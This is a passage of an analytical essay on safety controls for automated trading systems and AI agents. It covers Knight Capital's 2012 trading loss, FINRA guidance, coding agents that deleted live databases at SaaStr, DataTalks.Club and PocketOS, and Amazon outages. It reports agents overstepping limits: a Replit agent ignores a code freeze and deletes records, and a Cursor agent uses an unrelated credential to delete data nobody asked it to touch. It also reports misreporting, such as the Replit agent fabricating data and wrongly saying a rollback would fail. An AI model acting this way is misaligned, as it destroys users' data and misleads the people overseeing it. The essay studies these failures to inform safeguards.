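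These figures probably overstate how many hospitals check a model before relying on it. The survey asked what share of models the hospital had evaluated, but not when, so a test done two years after a model was introduced counts the same as one done before. It also accepted tests on data from the hospital "or health system", so a small hospital in a chain could count a test done at a larger one with different patients. Only about half of hospitals responded in 2024, and 15% of those using models did not know how many of their models anyone had tested for accuracy. However, 58% reported monitoring most or all of their models after introducing them, which can catch problems that a test missed.

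Generative AI, used for tasks such as drafting notes from recorded consultations, has since become more common in American hospitals than predictive AI, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (2026). There appears to be no comparable national figure for how many hospitals test AI agents on their own patients before use. The government survey was about models that display a score or recommendation, so it would not cover an agent that placed orders itself.

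Checking such an agent's accuracy against past records would be necessary but not sufficient. Pittsburgh's order-entry system could have passed such a test, because drug injuries had fallen and the problem was that urgent drugs arrived late. Packard's trial alongside the paper process was a better model because it could show how long an order took to get from the doctor, through other people and computers, to the child.

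## Knight Capital's 45 minutes of automated trading

Unlike the Pittsburgh hospital, Knight Capital had years of experience with the kind of technology that failed. Knight, a stockbroker in Jersey City, had used software to send orders to stock exchanges since at least 2003. In 2011 and 2012 it handled about 10% of all trading in listed American shares. For about 45 minutes on August 1, 2012, its order software bought and sold shares that nobody had ordered, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

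The most detailed account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them.

### What an order router does

A customer who wants 10,000 shares may not find anyone selling that many at once. An automated order router takes the customer's order, known as the parent, and sends smaller "child" orders to several exchanges. If the first child orders buy 4,000 shares, the router subtracts them from the total and looks for the remaining 6,000, stopping when none remain. If it didn't keep this count, it would carry on buying, and the broker would own the extra shares.

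Knight's router, SMARS, handled at least 1% of all trading in listed American shares. It followed fixed rules, so it was not an AI agent, but it could commit Knight's money thousands of times a minute without human approval.

### A retired function comes back

The SEC traced the accident back nine years:

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. In 2005, it moved the share count to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg, which could no longer tell when an order was complete.
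2. In July 2012, Knight wrote new router code for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, due to start on August 1. To activate the new code, programmers reused a flag, a yes/no setting on an order, that had once activated Power Peg. They meant to delete Power Peg at the same time.
3. From July 27, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required it.
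4. At about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, early orders for the new program began to trigger automatic emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight's system sent 97 of them to staff before the market opened at 9:30. Staff did not generally read such messages when they arrived, and nobody acted on these.
5. When trading opened, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending child orders however many shares it had already bought or sold. Another part of Knight's system had registered that the parent orders were complete, but it did not pass this on to the router.
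6. Engineers looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers began running Power Peg too.

The router turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million completed trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight was left owning $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks and owing $3.15 billion of shares in the other 74, which it had sold without owning. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by over 10%, so other investors also traded at distorted prices.

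Knight installed the code over several days, but this presumably did not test it on real orders as a staged release would, because the exchange's program did not start until August 1. The early-morning orders that day were the nearest thing to a trial. They exposed the fault, and Knight had nearly an hour and a half to respond.

### Ten million dollars a minute

The loss divided by the duration is

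$460 million ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million per minute.

The rate of $10.2 million a minute is an average, since the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight got rid of the shares. Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-Q* (2012), the parent company's quarterly accounts, puts its cash at $365 million and its equity (assets minus debts) at about $1.5 billion on June 30. At that rate, the router's losses would have equaled the company's profit for the whole quarter, $3.3 million, in about 20 seconds, all its cash in 36 minutes, and all its equity in under two and a half hours.

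Knight survived by raising $400 million within five days from investors, who got preferred stock convertible into about 73% of the company's common shares. The company reported that its brokerage subsidiaries had met their regulatory capital requirements throughout, but the SEC found "significant net capital problems".

The speed also made the accident hard to supervise. Knight Capital Group (2012) reported averaging 3.3 million trades a day in its American share-dealing business that spring, or about 8,500 a minute over a normal trading day. The faulty router averaged 89,000 trades a minute. Senior staff saw large positions building up as soon as the market opened, but the monitoring screen did not show the limits, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy.

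### What a limit would have stopped

The unwanted shares collected in an internal account with a $2 million limit that nothing enforced automatically. Knight also had no firm-wide limit that would block further orders.

Knight's positions and losses give a rough estimate of what such limits would have saved. Its unwanted positions, counting both the stock it owned and the stock it owed, totaled $6.65 billion, or $148 million for each minute of trading. Knight lost about 7 cents on each dollar of these positions.

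A firm-wide limit can't be tight, because a dealer holds a lot of shares on an ordinary day. At the end of June, Knight owned $1.64 billion of shares and owed another $1.26 billion, about $2.9 billion in total. A limit below that would have stopped its normal business. The table assumes that Knight began the day with its end-of-June holdings, that the unwanted positions grew steadily, and that losses were proportional to the size of those positions.

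| Automatic limit | Unwanted positions before it stops orders | Time | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million on the internal account | $2 million | 1 second | $0.1 million |
| Firm-wide, 20% above normal holdings | $0.58 billion | 4 minutes | $40 million |
| Firm-wide, 50% above normal holdings | $1.45 billion | 10 minutes | $100 million |
| None (what happened) | $6.65 billion | 45 minutes | $460 million |

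Even the loosest of these limits would have prevented more than three-quarters of the loss. The estimates for the firm-wide limits are probably too high, since smaller positions would have moved prices less. The times are less certain, because trading presumably sped up after the attempted fix.

A limit also has to count orders that the router has sent but exchanges have not yet filled. Knight's existing position limits for some trading groups left these orders out. At about 1,500 executions a second, a limit that counts only completed trades reacts late.

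Comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it would have been a more precise check than a firm-wide limit. It could have caught the problem on the first parent order, after a few hundred shares rather than a few hundred million dollars. But it works only for this type of fault, while a firm-wide limit, though cruder and slower, works even if nobody knows what is wrong.

### The six control points

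| Control point | Knight, August 1, 2012 |
|---|---|
| Authority | The router could trade with the firm's money, with no automatic cap on the total |
| Local knowledge | Nobody had retested Power Peg since the 2005 change |
| Release | No second check and no written installation procedure for the router |
| Supervision | Staff did not act on the emails; the monitoring screen showed positions without limits |
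| Stopping | No procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system |
| Recovery | Removing the new code spread the fault; Knight had to dispose of the positions at a loss |

All six points were deficient. These failures aren't independent, because a firm that neglects one routine for a system probably neglects others. The SEC was looking for violations too, so finding all six is less surprising than in the earlier illustration, where each point failed independently in 30% of deployments and six failures together would be very rare. We also don't know how many other brokers in 2012 let a single technician install code unchecked and never had an accident.

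### Why experience did not help

Knight is hard to explain with a simple learning-curve theory, under which a firm making over 3 million trades a day should have been about as safe as any broker.

I think the better explanation is that Knight had plenty of trading experience, but the dangerous activity that week was changing the router's software. The relevant measure of exposure is then the number of software installations, for which there is no public figure. The number of trades is a poor measure of how well a firm installs code.

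The know-how also existed elsewhere in the firm. According to the SEC, other groups at Knight had written procedures for developing and installing code, and one trading group had strategies that shut down automatically when their profits or losses passed a limit. Horowitz's measures treat organizational capital as a property of a whole organization, but at Knight it varied between groups, and the group responsible for the router had less of it.

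Knight had also had a smaller accident in October 2011. Staff ran a disaster recovery test over a weekend using made-up data, and on Monday morning one desk's system was still using that data to quote prices. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm restricted that system's hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added a line to a checklist. It did not consider more generally what would stop a faulty system from sending orders. The SEC had the benefit of hindsight when it criticized this response as too narrow, but the October loss itself is evidence from before the larger accident.

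Knight's new code failed on its first day of real use. This fits the prediction that accidents come early, but only if "early" means soon after a change. It is weak support, because a fault in a new installation usually shows up on first use, however careful the firm is.

Charles Perrow's normal accidents theory fits the origin of the fault well. An abandoned function, a relocated counter, a reused flag and a missed server were each harmless alone, and their combination was hard to foresee. Jeffrey Ding could point out that two of the four date from software decisions made in 2003 and 2005. But the missing routines explain the size of the loss better than either theory does. The SEC thought a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the incident, and a firm-wide limit would have contained the damage even if no one had foreseen the combination.

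### A rule already in force

Knight was legally required to have such limits. In the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the regulator adopted Rule 15c3-5, usually known as the Market Access Rule. It covers brokers that can trade directly on an exchange or that give customers this access. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker's controls must be reasonably designed to do the following before an order goes out:

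- Reject it if it would take a customer or the whole firm over a preset credit or capital limit.
- Reject it if its price or size is unreasonable, or if it appears to duplicate another order.
- Block it if it breaks a regulation that applies before entry, or if the customer may not trade that security.

The broker must also restrict access to its trading systems to people it has approved and immediately report completed trades to surveillance staff. It must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify annually that they comply.

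Brokers had to start complying with the rule on July 14, 2011, more than a year before the accident, although the SEC postponed some requirements until November 30 of that year. Knight's compliance department had assessed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. According to the SEC, the assessment mostly consisted of listing the controls that Knight already had and confirming that they worked. Nobody had considered what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. Many of the existing controls did work. For example, Knight checked orders before they reached the router and capped how far an order's price could be from the market price. But the cap did not apply to the 212 orders, because Knight had received them before the market opened and intended them for the opening auction.

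Later reviews had the same gap. Staff disagreed about whether some written procedures required them to evaluate a control or only to note that it existed. The list of systems and controls was still incomplete in the summer of 2012. In March of that year, the chief executive signed a certificate stating only that Knight had "processes" to comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error and that the chief executive sincerely believed the firm complied.

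Although the rule required a routine, Knight produced documents and held an honest but mistaken belief in its controls. No outsider had to see the controls work before the router could trade. A nuclear readiness review like those described earlier would have required a demonstration, such as sending duplicate orders through a test copy of the router to see if they were blocked. FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers, has since moved in this direction. Its *Market Access Rule* describes periodic testing of these controls as the basis for the chief executive's certificate.

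Knight later paid a $12 million penalty, about as much as the router had lost every 70 seconds, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The case does not show that the rule is useless, because a broker whose limits block a runaway program does not become a case study.

### Citigroup, 2022

In a later accident at Citigroup, the bank's controls worked only in part. On May 2, 2022, a trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly entered an order for $444 billion. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that the controls blocked $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell gradually over the rest of the day, which sold $1.4 billion of shares across European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order.

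The regulator criticized Citigroup for having no control that would reject the whole order, and for letting the trader dismiss a pop-up alert without reading all the warnings in it. The bank's monitoring staff were also too slow to escalate the alerts. In 2024, the regulator and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank about £62 million in total.

Although the error was enormous, the algorithm sold less than 1% of what it received, largely because it was slow and the trader knew how to cancel. Knight's router was fast, and Knight's engineers did not know what they were trying to stop. Limiting speed therefore protects a firm differently from limiting size, because it gives people time to notice an error.

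### Regulators on AI agents

American brokers are beginning to explore AI agents. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025, discussed the risks of agents for the first time, according to a summary by the law firm Debevoise, *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA warned that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority their users meant to give them, misuse sensitive data, or lack the specialist knowledge a task requires. It added that long chains of steps can be hard to trace afterwards.

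FINRA suggested that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, where to require human oversight, how to record the agent's actions, and how to restrict what it can do. For generative AI in general, it also suggested that firms test robustly and track which model version they used and when. Knight lacked an equivalent record, since nobody there knew that the eighth server was running old code. The suggestions cover most of the six control points, but those on agents do not cover how to halt an agent quickly or reverse its actions.

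These are suggestions, and FINRA's *Types of AI Agents* (2026) carries a disclaimer that it creates no new legal requirements. In January 2026, FINRA published another post on agents. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026) reported that FINRA invited firms to describe their approach to the technology. By December 2026, the regulator wanted firms to tighten their controls on AI, according to Almazora's *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (2026).

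FINRA considers its rules technology-neutral and says that securities law still applies to firms that use AI. If a broker let an agent send orders to an exchange, the Market Access Rule would presumably require the same checks as for SMARS. This is an advantage over most other industries. The checks apply to the order, so the broker can use them without understanding why the agent placed it, but would need to make sure that the agent could not change the limits.

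The approach is harder to copy when damage cannot be totaled in dollars as it happens. A company whose agent tidies customer records could still use a separate program to cap deletions per hour. For the 40,000-record database described earlier, a cap of 100 an hour would give staff most of a working day before the agent could delete 2% of the records. The cap would not stop a single command that deletes the whole database, so the company would also have to withhold permission to run it.

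## Coding agents that deleted live databases, 2025 and 2026

Between July 2025 and April 2026, AI coding agents deleted the live databases of three small organizations. Each organization had, knowingly or not, given its agent the power to delete everything at once, so a cap on deletions per hour would not have helped. In each case, the founder working with the agent published an account.

| | SaaStr | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS |
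|---|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2025 | February 26, 2026 | April 24, 2026 |
| Agent | Replit's agent | Claude Code | Cursor, running Claude |
| Task | Building an app | Moving a second website to the cloud | Routine work on a test system |
| Access | The app's only database | Control of the live infrastructure | A credential for the whole hosting account |
| Time taken | Seconds, by the agent's account | About an hour from the start of work | 9 seconds |
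| Lost at first | About 2,400 records | 2.5 years of coursework and its snapshots | The live database and its backups |
| Source of recovery | Apparently Replit's rollback | A snapshot held by Amazon | Railway's offsite backups |

### Replit's agent and the code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was trying out Replit, a service that hosts apps and supplies an AI agent to write them. By the eighth day he was complaining of "rogue changes, lies, code overwrites, and making up fake data", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* (2025).

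Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. SaaStr counts eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters, but the agent kept changing code. When some database queries came back empty, it ran commands that erased the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Lemkin discovered this on day nine and was posting about it by July 18 (SFist, 2025). The agent could reach live records because Replit apps used one database for both testing and real data, which Lemkin's company had not realized.

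The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but Fortune reports that he recovered the data manually. The Stack (2025) quotes Replit documentation describing a rollback that covered database changes, but the agent had no access to that documentation.

The agent's statement that it had "panicked", which press reports emphasized, is weak evidence about the cause. The agent generated the explanation when Lemkin asked for one, was wrong about the rollback, and claimed to have destroyed "months of work" on a nine-day-old project.

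### DataTalks.Club's missing inventory

*How I Dropped Our Production Database* (alexeyondata) is Alexey Grigorev's account of an accident involving Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud infrastructure from a written description. Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering online. Terraform keeps a state file, an inventory of what it has built. Without that file, it proceeds as if nothing exists yet.

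1. Grigorev wanted to move a second website to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud service that already hosted the course platform. Claude Code advised keeping the two apart. Grigorev combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.
2. The state file was still on Grigorev's old computer, so Terraform began building a duplicate of everything. Grigorev noticed the long list of new items and stopped the agent, but some duplicates already existed.
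3. Grigorev told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and meanwhile copied the old Terraform folder across.
4. The agent unpacked the folder. This replaced the current inventory with the old one, which listed the live course platform. Grigorev did not notice.
5. The agent announced that it would remove the duplicates with Terraform's destroy command, since Terraform had created them. That seemed logical to Grigorev, who let it continue. The command removed the platform's database, network and servers.

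AWS's automatic snapshots disappeared too. Grigorev paid for a higher support tier, which added about 10% to the bill. AWS staff then found a snapshot that the customer's console did not show and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone held 1,943,200 rows.

Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but Grigorev had already caught it, and the deletion would not have happened without the swapped inventory. Lack of skill was not the problem either, since Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* points out that Grigorev teaches Terraform. Grigorev was watching and read what the agent intended to do before it acted, but did not know which inventory the command would use. Reading the list of items to be destroyed would have shown this.

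### PocketOS's nine seconds

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the accident a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. An agent in Cursor, a coding tool, was working on a test system when it found a credential mismatch. Without being asked to delete anything, it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company.

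To delete the volume, the agent needed a different credential, and it found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that credential to manage web addresses and did not know it also let the holder delete live data. Railway's system deleted the volume, which held both the live database and its backups, without asking for confirmation.

The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding later bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

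Crane's post dates the deletion to a Friday, the day after an April 23 announcement, and the AI Incident Database also gives April 24. Good Morning America (2026) implies Saturday, which is probably a mistake.

The more important disagreement is over whether PocketOS got all its data back. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, wrote in May that PocketOS had recovered from the three-month-old backup and still had significant gaps. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry, also lists significant data loss. Both match Crane's first post, written before Railway had found anything. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces a later post, dated April 27, in which Crane announced that Railway had recovered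 the data. Railway says the customer has all of it back. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) says only that Railway recovered "a more recent backup", which might lack the last few hours before the deletion. So the three-month gap was temporary, but the claim that nothing is missing rests mainly on Railway's statement.

Crane and the chief executive of Railway both say the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in contact, but PocketOS had waited more than 30 hours without an answer. Railway told Chandler that much of the delay arose because a support engineer thought someone else was already handling the request. Railway had a working backup, but its routine for getting the backup to a customer in an emergency had failed.

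### Why written instructions did not hold

At a company with change control, the release system normally rejects changes during a code freeze. Lemkin's freeze was a message to the agent, whose access did not change. SaaStr says nobody could have enforced a real freeze within Replit's design at the time.

An instruction can make a harmful action less likely, but over many sessions a small chance adds up. Suppose an agent obeys a rule against deletion 99.9% of the time, and meets 1,000 situations in which deleting something looks useful. If these are independent, the chance of at least one violation is

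1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

If the agent has no permission to delete, the chance is zero however many situations it meets. (The 99.9% is invented, but the offline rebuilds by Wang and colleagues include the Replit incident.)

Rules also have gaps. The safety rule that PocketOS's agent quoted afterwards forbade destructive "git commands" (git is a program for tracking versions of code). Read literally, the rule did not cover a request to a hosting company to delete storage. A rule against touching live data might have failed too. According to the agent's explanation, it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test system. If so, it could have broken such a rule by mistake while trying to follow it.

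Crane concluded that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing", and that enforcement belongs in the systems an agent acts on. As a small example, Railway's documentation now describes a file-deletion command that does not run when an AI agent invokes it, so a human must run it instead.

### Backups within the agent's reach

A backup protects against a failure only if the same failure does not destroy it. Suppose a company has a 2% chance each year of losing its live database, and a 5% chance that its backup turns out to be useless when needed. If the two are independent, the chance of losing everything is

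0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1% a year.

If the command that deletes the database also deletes the backup, the chance of losing both is the full 2%, or 20 times as high. The company would look equally well protected in both cases, because its screen would show the same list of nightly backups.

PocketOS's backups were in the same volume as its database. Crane quotes Railway's documentation as stating that wiping a volume deletes its backups, so the weakness was documented before the accident. DataTalks.Club's snapshots were deleted along with its database because a single request told AWS to delete both. Storing them elsewhere would not have helped, since the agent's permissions covered the copies too. In both cases, the copy that survived was one that the customer, and therefore the agent, could not reach.

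Neither customer could have relied on those copies. Grigorev spent part of the night thinking the older coursework might be permanently lost, and Crane did not know whether Railway had anything. Like GitLab in 2017, the founders had backups but had not shown that they could return to a safe state.

Grigorev afterwards built the backup safeguards that DataTalks.Club had lacked. Each night at about 3 a.m., a program creates a new database from that night's backup, runs a simple query to test it, and keeps it in reserve until the next one is ready. He also keeps separate copies outside Terraform's control. The query shows that the new database can be read, but not that it contains every record, and someone with enough access to the AWS account could presumably still delete everything. Grigorev was considering separate accounts for development and live systems.

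### Who was responsible

Grigorev blamed himself for relying too much on the agent and on untested backups. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion of Lemkin's data unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. Replit supplied both the agent and the hosting, so it could not blame another vendor.

Four companies shared responsibility at PocketOS. Crane blamed Cursor because its advertised protection against destructive commands did not work, and Railway for its overly powerful credentials, its backups and its lack of confirmation. Crane left the model's role for later. When a critic objected that Crane was blaming everyone except PocketOS, Crane admitted that keeping a live credential on a company computer was a mistake, but compared the situation to paying for airbags that turn out not to exist.

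Railway described the cause to Chandler as a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned credential. In its fuller reply, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway said it did offer credentials limited to one workspace, project or environment, but conceded that its setup process had not made the choice obvious. This contradicts Crane's claim that every credential was all-powerful. But those limits restrict where a credential works, and Crane also wanted limits on what it can do. A credential for managing the live system's web addresses might have needed access to the live project anyway.

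Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. The technology critic David Gerard told Chandler that language models will always make such mistakes and that guardrails are patches added afterwards. If he is right, that is a reason to put the controls outside the model. A better model would still have made all three accidents less likely, and Grigorev got good advice from Anthropic's model about keeping the two sites apart.

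The table shows what the other parties could have supplied. It omits the model's developer because the developer could make a bad action less likely but did not control the credentials or the backups.

| Control point | Coding tool | Hosting company | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Block deletions without human approval | Limit credentials by operation | Keep live credentials away from the agent |
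| Local knowledge | Give the agent the host's documentation | Show what a credential permits | Know which data and inventory are live |
| Release | Require review before changes go live | Separate test and live databases | Read the list of planned changes |
| Supervision | Show the user exactly what a command will affect | Send a warning through another channel | Check that list against the live system |
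| Stopping | Enforce a freeze | Delay deletions | Interrupt the agent |
| Recovery | Describe recovery options accurately | Keep backups that survive a deletion | Test a restore from a separate copy |

Several of these would have been enough alone, so there is no single answer to which party caused the accident. The hosting company's controls have an advantage for prevention because one change protects every customer, including those who don't know they need it. Railway already held volumes deleted through its dashboard for 48 hours, but deletions requested by programs took effect immediately. Jeffrey Ding's theory about design fits this well, especially since Crane says customers had been asking for years for narrower credentials. Premature deployment also fits, because PocketOS and DataTalks.Club gave agents access to systems they had never tested restoring.

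The accidents are less useful for testing whether trouble comes early. Lemkin's came in the second week and Grigorev's during a first attempt on a new computer, but Crane does not report how long PocketOS had used the agent. All three are known because the founders involved wrote about them publicly, so they cannot be used to estimate an accident rate.

### What the companies changed

Replit began separating test and live databases within days. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and can inspect its data only through a read-only copy. Structural changes reach the live database when the user publishes the app and approves them. This safeguard depends on the user understanding the changes, though Replit flags those that could remove data and offers a trial on a temporary copy. However, some apps that users had copied from other apps still shared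 a live database with the original until Replit shut those databases down on June 8, 2026.

Replit now also keeps seven days of continuous history for each live database by default. Users can restore a database to any second in that period or turn the history off. A planning mode lets users talk to the agent without it changing anything. SaaStr welcomed this mode but doubted that it amounted to an enforceable freeze, since the agent can make changes again as soon as the user leaves it.

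Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions by programs, as it announced in *Changelog #0288* (2026) a week after the accident, and also delayed the deletion of backups. Two days is plenty of time to notice the loss of a database that a business can't run without, but perhaps not the loss of an archive that people open once a month. Railway also promised to make the scope of its credentials clearer. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's newer connection for agents, which uses short-lived credentials and a fixed set of tools, and adds that an agent therefore cannot "go rogue". This is an overstatement, because an agent can still misuse a permitted tool.

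Grigorev made the most drastic change by no longer letting agents at DataTalks.Club run any Terraform commands. Claude Code may draft a plan, which Grigorev reads and carries out by hand. This precaution changed the agent by removing its permissions, which contradicts Chandler's claim that none of Grigorev's precautions did so.

These fixes protect only the customers of the companies that made them. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season.

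## Amazon's outages of December 2025 and March 2026

Unlike SaaStr, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, Amazon has thousands of software engineers. Amazon says it has also had a process called Correction of Error for more than two decades, in which teams review operational failures together. Yet an AI agent was involved in an interruption at its cloud division, AWS, in December 2025, and an AI tool played some part in one of several outages of its shopping site in March 2026. These incidents suggest that accidents with agents are not limited to organizations without routines, although Amazon denies that AI was the cause in either case.

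### Cost Explorer, December 2025

AWS Cost Explorer shows customers what they are spending on AWS. In mid-December 2025 it stopped working in one of the company's two regions in mainland China. (AWS has 39 regions worldwide.)

The Financial Times reported on the interruption in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes its account. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make some changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated the agent as an extension of the engineer using it and gave it the same permissions. The engineer did not need a second person's approval, which such changes normally require.

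Amazon blames user error. It says a misconfigured role, meaning a set of permissions, gave the engineer "broader permissions than expected". Amazon considers AI's involvement a coincidence and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also says that no other service failed and that no customer asked about the interruption.

These accounts are closer than they sound. Both include an AI tool, an engineer with too much access, and a new rule afterwards that a colleague must review access to production systems. Amazon called the event brief, but its statements give no duration to set against the 13 hours. Either way the harm was small, since customers in one region could not look up their spending for half a day. (An unrelated AWS outage that October lasted some 15 hours and disrupted hundreds of companies, as Bloomberg's *Amazon Cloud Reputation Takes Hit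 After Outage Lasting 15 Hours* (2025) reported.)

Amazon also says that Kiro asks for authorization before acting unless the user changes that setting. So somebody either approved the deletion or had turned off the authorization requests. Amazon has not said which happened, and an engineer who approves a deletion without reading the request needs a different remedy from one who never sees a request.

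The Financial Times also reported a second incident involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening, and called the outages small but "entirely foreseeable". Amazon denies on its website that a second event affected AWS, calling the claim entirely false. In the reply that The Decoder quotes, Amazon said only that the incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", which does not rule out an internal failure.

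### The shopping site, March 2026

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week, according to the Financial Times report that Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, summarizes. Business Insider reported details of two from internal documents:

- On March 2, Amazon lost about 120,000 orders, and the documents listed an AI tool as a contributor. NDTV, which summarizes Business Insider's reporting, connects one of the outages to Amazon's coding assistant Q.
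- On March 5, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders after someone released a change without going through the formal approval process. For about six hours, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts.

Amazon attributed the second outage, which lasted six hours on March 5, to "a software code deployment" (Rogelberg, 2026, *'Proceed with caution'*). Nothing in these reports connects that deployment to AI. This limits how much of the damage can be blamed on AI, because the March 5 outage accounted for about 98% of the orders lost in the two incidents. (Lost orders are presumably estimated from normal sales, and some shoppers will have come back later.) Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* includes Amazon's denial but still presents the week as a reminder that large organizations can stumble when they deploy AI, though the March 5 outage is a poor example of this.

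Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's infrastructure, devoted part of a weekly operations meeting on March 10 to the outages. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), the briefing note listed "novel GenAI usage for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established" among the contributing factors. An early version also named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but the Financial Times, which saw two versions, reported that this reference had been removed before the meeting. According to Nolan's *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (2026), CNBC also reported the deletion.

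The deletion is hard to interpret because somebody may have wanted to protect Amazon's AI products from embarrassment, or an engineer may have checked the incidents and found the draft was wrong. The remark about safeguards is more useful evidence, because it describes the state of Amazon's routines and staff wrote it for colleagues. But they wrote it after the outages, when a missing safeguard is easiest to see.

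In its public reply, Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. By its account, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems then let the mistake spread further than they should have. Amazon did not date this incident, but it was presumably the one on March 2. This is compatible with the phrase "AI-assisted changes", since an engineer can act on an AI tool's advice without using code the tool wrote. Amazon also said that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial assertions.

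### Routines built around an engineer

AWS had access controls and a practice of second approvals before it introduced Kiro. By either account of the December outage, these did not restrain the agent, probably in part because AWS had designed them for people.

Companies often give engineers wider permissions than they need, because trimming each role takes work and most people use only a fraction of their access. An engineer who can delete a live environment will usually wonder who is using it, ask a colleague, or worry about being blamed. These habits help make broad permissions tolerable, though no access policy mentions them. An agent that is given the engineer's role gets the permissions without the habits. It may also have learned that rebuilding from scratch is a quick, clean repair, which is often true on a test system.

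Something similar may have happened with the wiki. A person who opens an old page can see when it was last edited, notice a broken link, or remember that the team that wrote it no longer exists, so a company can get by with a badly maintained wiki for years. An AI tool that turns the same page into a confidently worded paragraph removes many of those clues. Amazon has not said whether the engineer saw the original page. The tool only gave advice, which the engineer carried out, so we can learn less from this accident than from the December one about giving agents authority.

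A routine can also cover AI-assisted work on paper and be too small for it. CodeRabbit, a company that sells code review, examined 470 proposed changes to open-source projects and found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written code as in human-written code, according to Nolan. Suppose engineers with AI tools also submit 50% more changes. Their reviewers then face

1.5 × 1.7 = 2.55

times as many issues as before. If the reviewers used to catch 90% of issues and, being rushed, now catch 80%, the number that gets through is about five times what it was. Nobody has published such figures for Amazon, but one of its engineers told Nolan that people were relying on AI so much that they "stop reviewing the code altogether".

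The table sorts what is publicly known by the six control points and assumes that the wiki incident was the one on March 2.

| Control point | Cost Explorer, December | Shopping site, March 2 | Shopping site, March 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Role broader than expected | Engineer acted, not the tool | Not reported |
| Local knowledge | Not reported | Outdated wiki | Not reported |
| Release | No second approval | Mistake spread too far | Change skipped formal approval |
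| Supervision | Unclear whether anyone approved the deletion | Engineer did not catch the bad advice | Not reported |
| Stopping | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Recovery | 13 hours, by the Financial Times account | Not reported | About six hours |

Release is the only stage where something went wrong in all three outages. On March 5 the retail division had an approval process, but someone bypassed it. A process that people can skip will not reliably stop an agent that works with a person's permissions either. Lemkin's code freeze could also be bypassed, although Amazon had far more ways to enforce its rules.

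Amazon responded to a small failure more thoroughly than many companies would. It says it reviews incidents whether or not they affected customers, and AWS introduced mandatory peer review after an interruption that few people noticed. High-reliability researchers look for this sort of behavior. It is unclear whether the retail division adopted the same rule before March. Knight Capital had drawn too narrow a lesson from its smaller accident in 2011, and a company as divided as Amazon could easily make the same mistake if only one division learns from a failure.

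### If Amazon is right

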